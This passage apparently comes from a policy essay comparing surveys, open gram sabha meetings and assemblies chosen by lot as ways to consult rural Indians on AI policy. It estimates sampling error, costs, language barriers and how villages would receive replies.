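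On these assumptions the survey is easily the most informative, although it is less precise than one would expect from 16,000 interviews. People who don't answer cause a 4-point error, four times the margin from chance. As a result, the survey is only as accurate as a perfect random sample of about 150 people. If interviewers went back until 95 percent had answered, that error would fall to 1 point, and the survey would be as accurate as a random sample of about 1,900. An organiser with spare money should spend it on repeat visits and phone calls to migrants before adding more interviews.

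Surveys work best for questions about experience, such as whether the app failed to recognise a worker last month. They work badly when people must choose between values they have never considered, because an interviewer at the door has no time to brief them and they have nobody to argue with. Many people would give an answer anyway. A survey can also leave a ministry's choice of questions unchallenged, and answering one would give people little reason to accept the resulting rule.

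Anyone may attend an open meeting and raise matters that the ministry didn't ask about. Taking part may also make people think the decision fairer, as in Indonesia's village votes. But an AI item would have to compete for space on an agenda that central ministries largely fill. According to Webindia123, villagers' suggestions on 2 October 2026 went into their own village's development plan, so a suggestion about software would have had no route to the ministry responsible for it.

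Replying to the meetings would also be a large job. If an official spent ten minutes reading each village's report, 242,000 reports would take about 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people. That is affordable, and AI could group similar requests so that one answer served thousands of villages. It would be harder to get each answer back to the right village and have somebody read it out there. In Bhanja's national study, 87 percent of respondents said that gram sabhas receive grievances, but 63 percent said that grievances are recorded and followed up. The sample included council insiders, who had reason to give favourable answers.

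### Assemblies by lot in practice

People need time to discuss questions about values, and an assembly chosen by lot gives them that time. Organisers would randomly select villages, then names from each village's electoral roll. A helper would visit each person, explain the meeting, and offer to pay for the two days. Twenty-four people could divide into three groups, one or two for women only, and spend the first day on cases and the second on recommendations.

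The 10-point error from refusals is a serious weakness, but organisers can reduce it in ways that are impossible at an open meeting. They know who refused, so they can replace a labourer with another labourer and a widow with another widow. They can also ask everyone they invite a few questions at the door, including those who refuse, to measure how much the two groups' views differ. If 60 percent of assembly members favour a rule before the discussion and 40 percent of refusers do, the report should include both figures.

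Later discussion creates a different problem, because by the second evening the 24 members have heard the same arguments and their views are more alike. If *ρ* rose from 0.05 to 0.20, the 2,400 members would count as about 430 instead of 1,120, and the margin of error would rise from about 3 points to nearly 5. This matters little if the assemblies report their reasons, as they should, and leave the percentages to the survey.

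Language becomes the main difficulty at the national stage. A village assembly can work in one or two local languages, but a national assembly of 150 people might need 15. With 105 possible language pairs, interpreters would have to pass everything through Hindi or English, which slows the discussion and favours members who speak those languages. Members could instead spend most of their time in groups that share a language and meet together only to compare conclusions. A speaker of Santali or Bodo might still be the only person there who speaks that language, and would need a personal interpreter for all six days. Machine translation could help, but not yet for the dialects with the highest error rates.

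The national assembly would also receive more recommendations than it could discuss. If each of the 100 villages sent five, it would receive 500. At twenty minutes each, they would take 167 hours, and six days of seven hours provide 42. Someone would have to merge them first, and that person would control much of the agenda, as council presidents do in the gram sabha. The organisers could have two people merge the recommendations separately, publish both versions, and, on the first morning, let the members vote on which subjects to discuss. They should then publish a list of what the assembly didn't reach.

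With 2,400 members, there would be about one for every 350,000 rural Indians, so almost nobody would know a member. Even a fair draw would then be a weak basis for asking 840 million people to accept the result. Kerala dealt with a similar problem by letting villagers follow a request from the ward meeting through each later stage.

The designs can support one another if they use the same villages. Interviewers could survey 16 people in each of 1,000 villages, and 100 of those villages could then each hold an assembly. The survey would show whether the assembly's members started with views like their neighbours'. Each of the 100 villages would then hold an ordinary gram sabha, where the assembly's members would read out their recommendations and anybody could object. Including the survey, the process would take about 7,700 paid days of participants' time, a hundredth of the unpaid time that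 a fifteen-minute item at every gram sabha would take.

The ministry would then owe answers to 100 villages, few enough for a small team to write to each one about each of its recommendations, in the village's language, and to send an official to the next gram sabha to explain. Haryana planned a larger campaign for October to December 2026, to collect suggestions for reform from every village. IANS's *Reform Utsav* (2026) reports that the state's chief secretary wanted a "clear, structured and time-bound mechanism" for carrying suggestions through to implementation. A consultation on AI would need such a deadline too, and the ministry could set it before the first village met.
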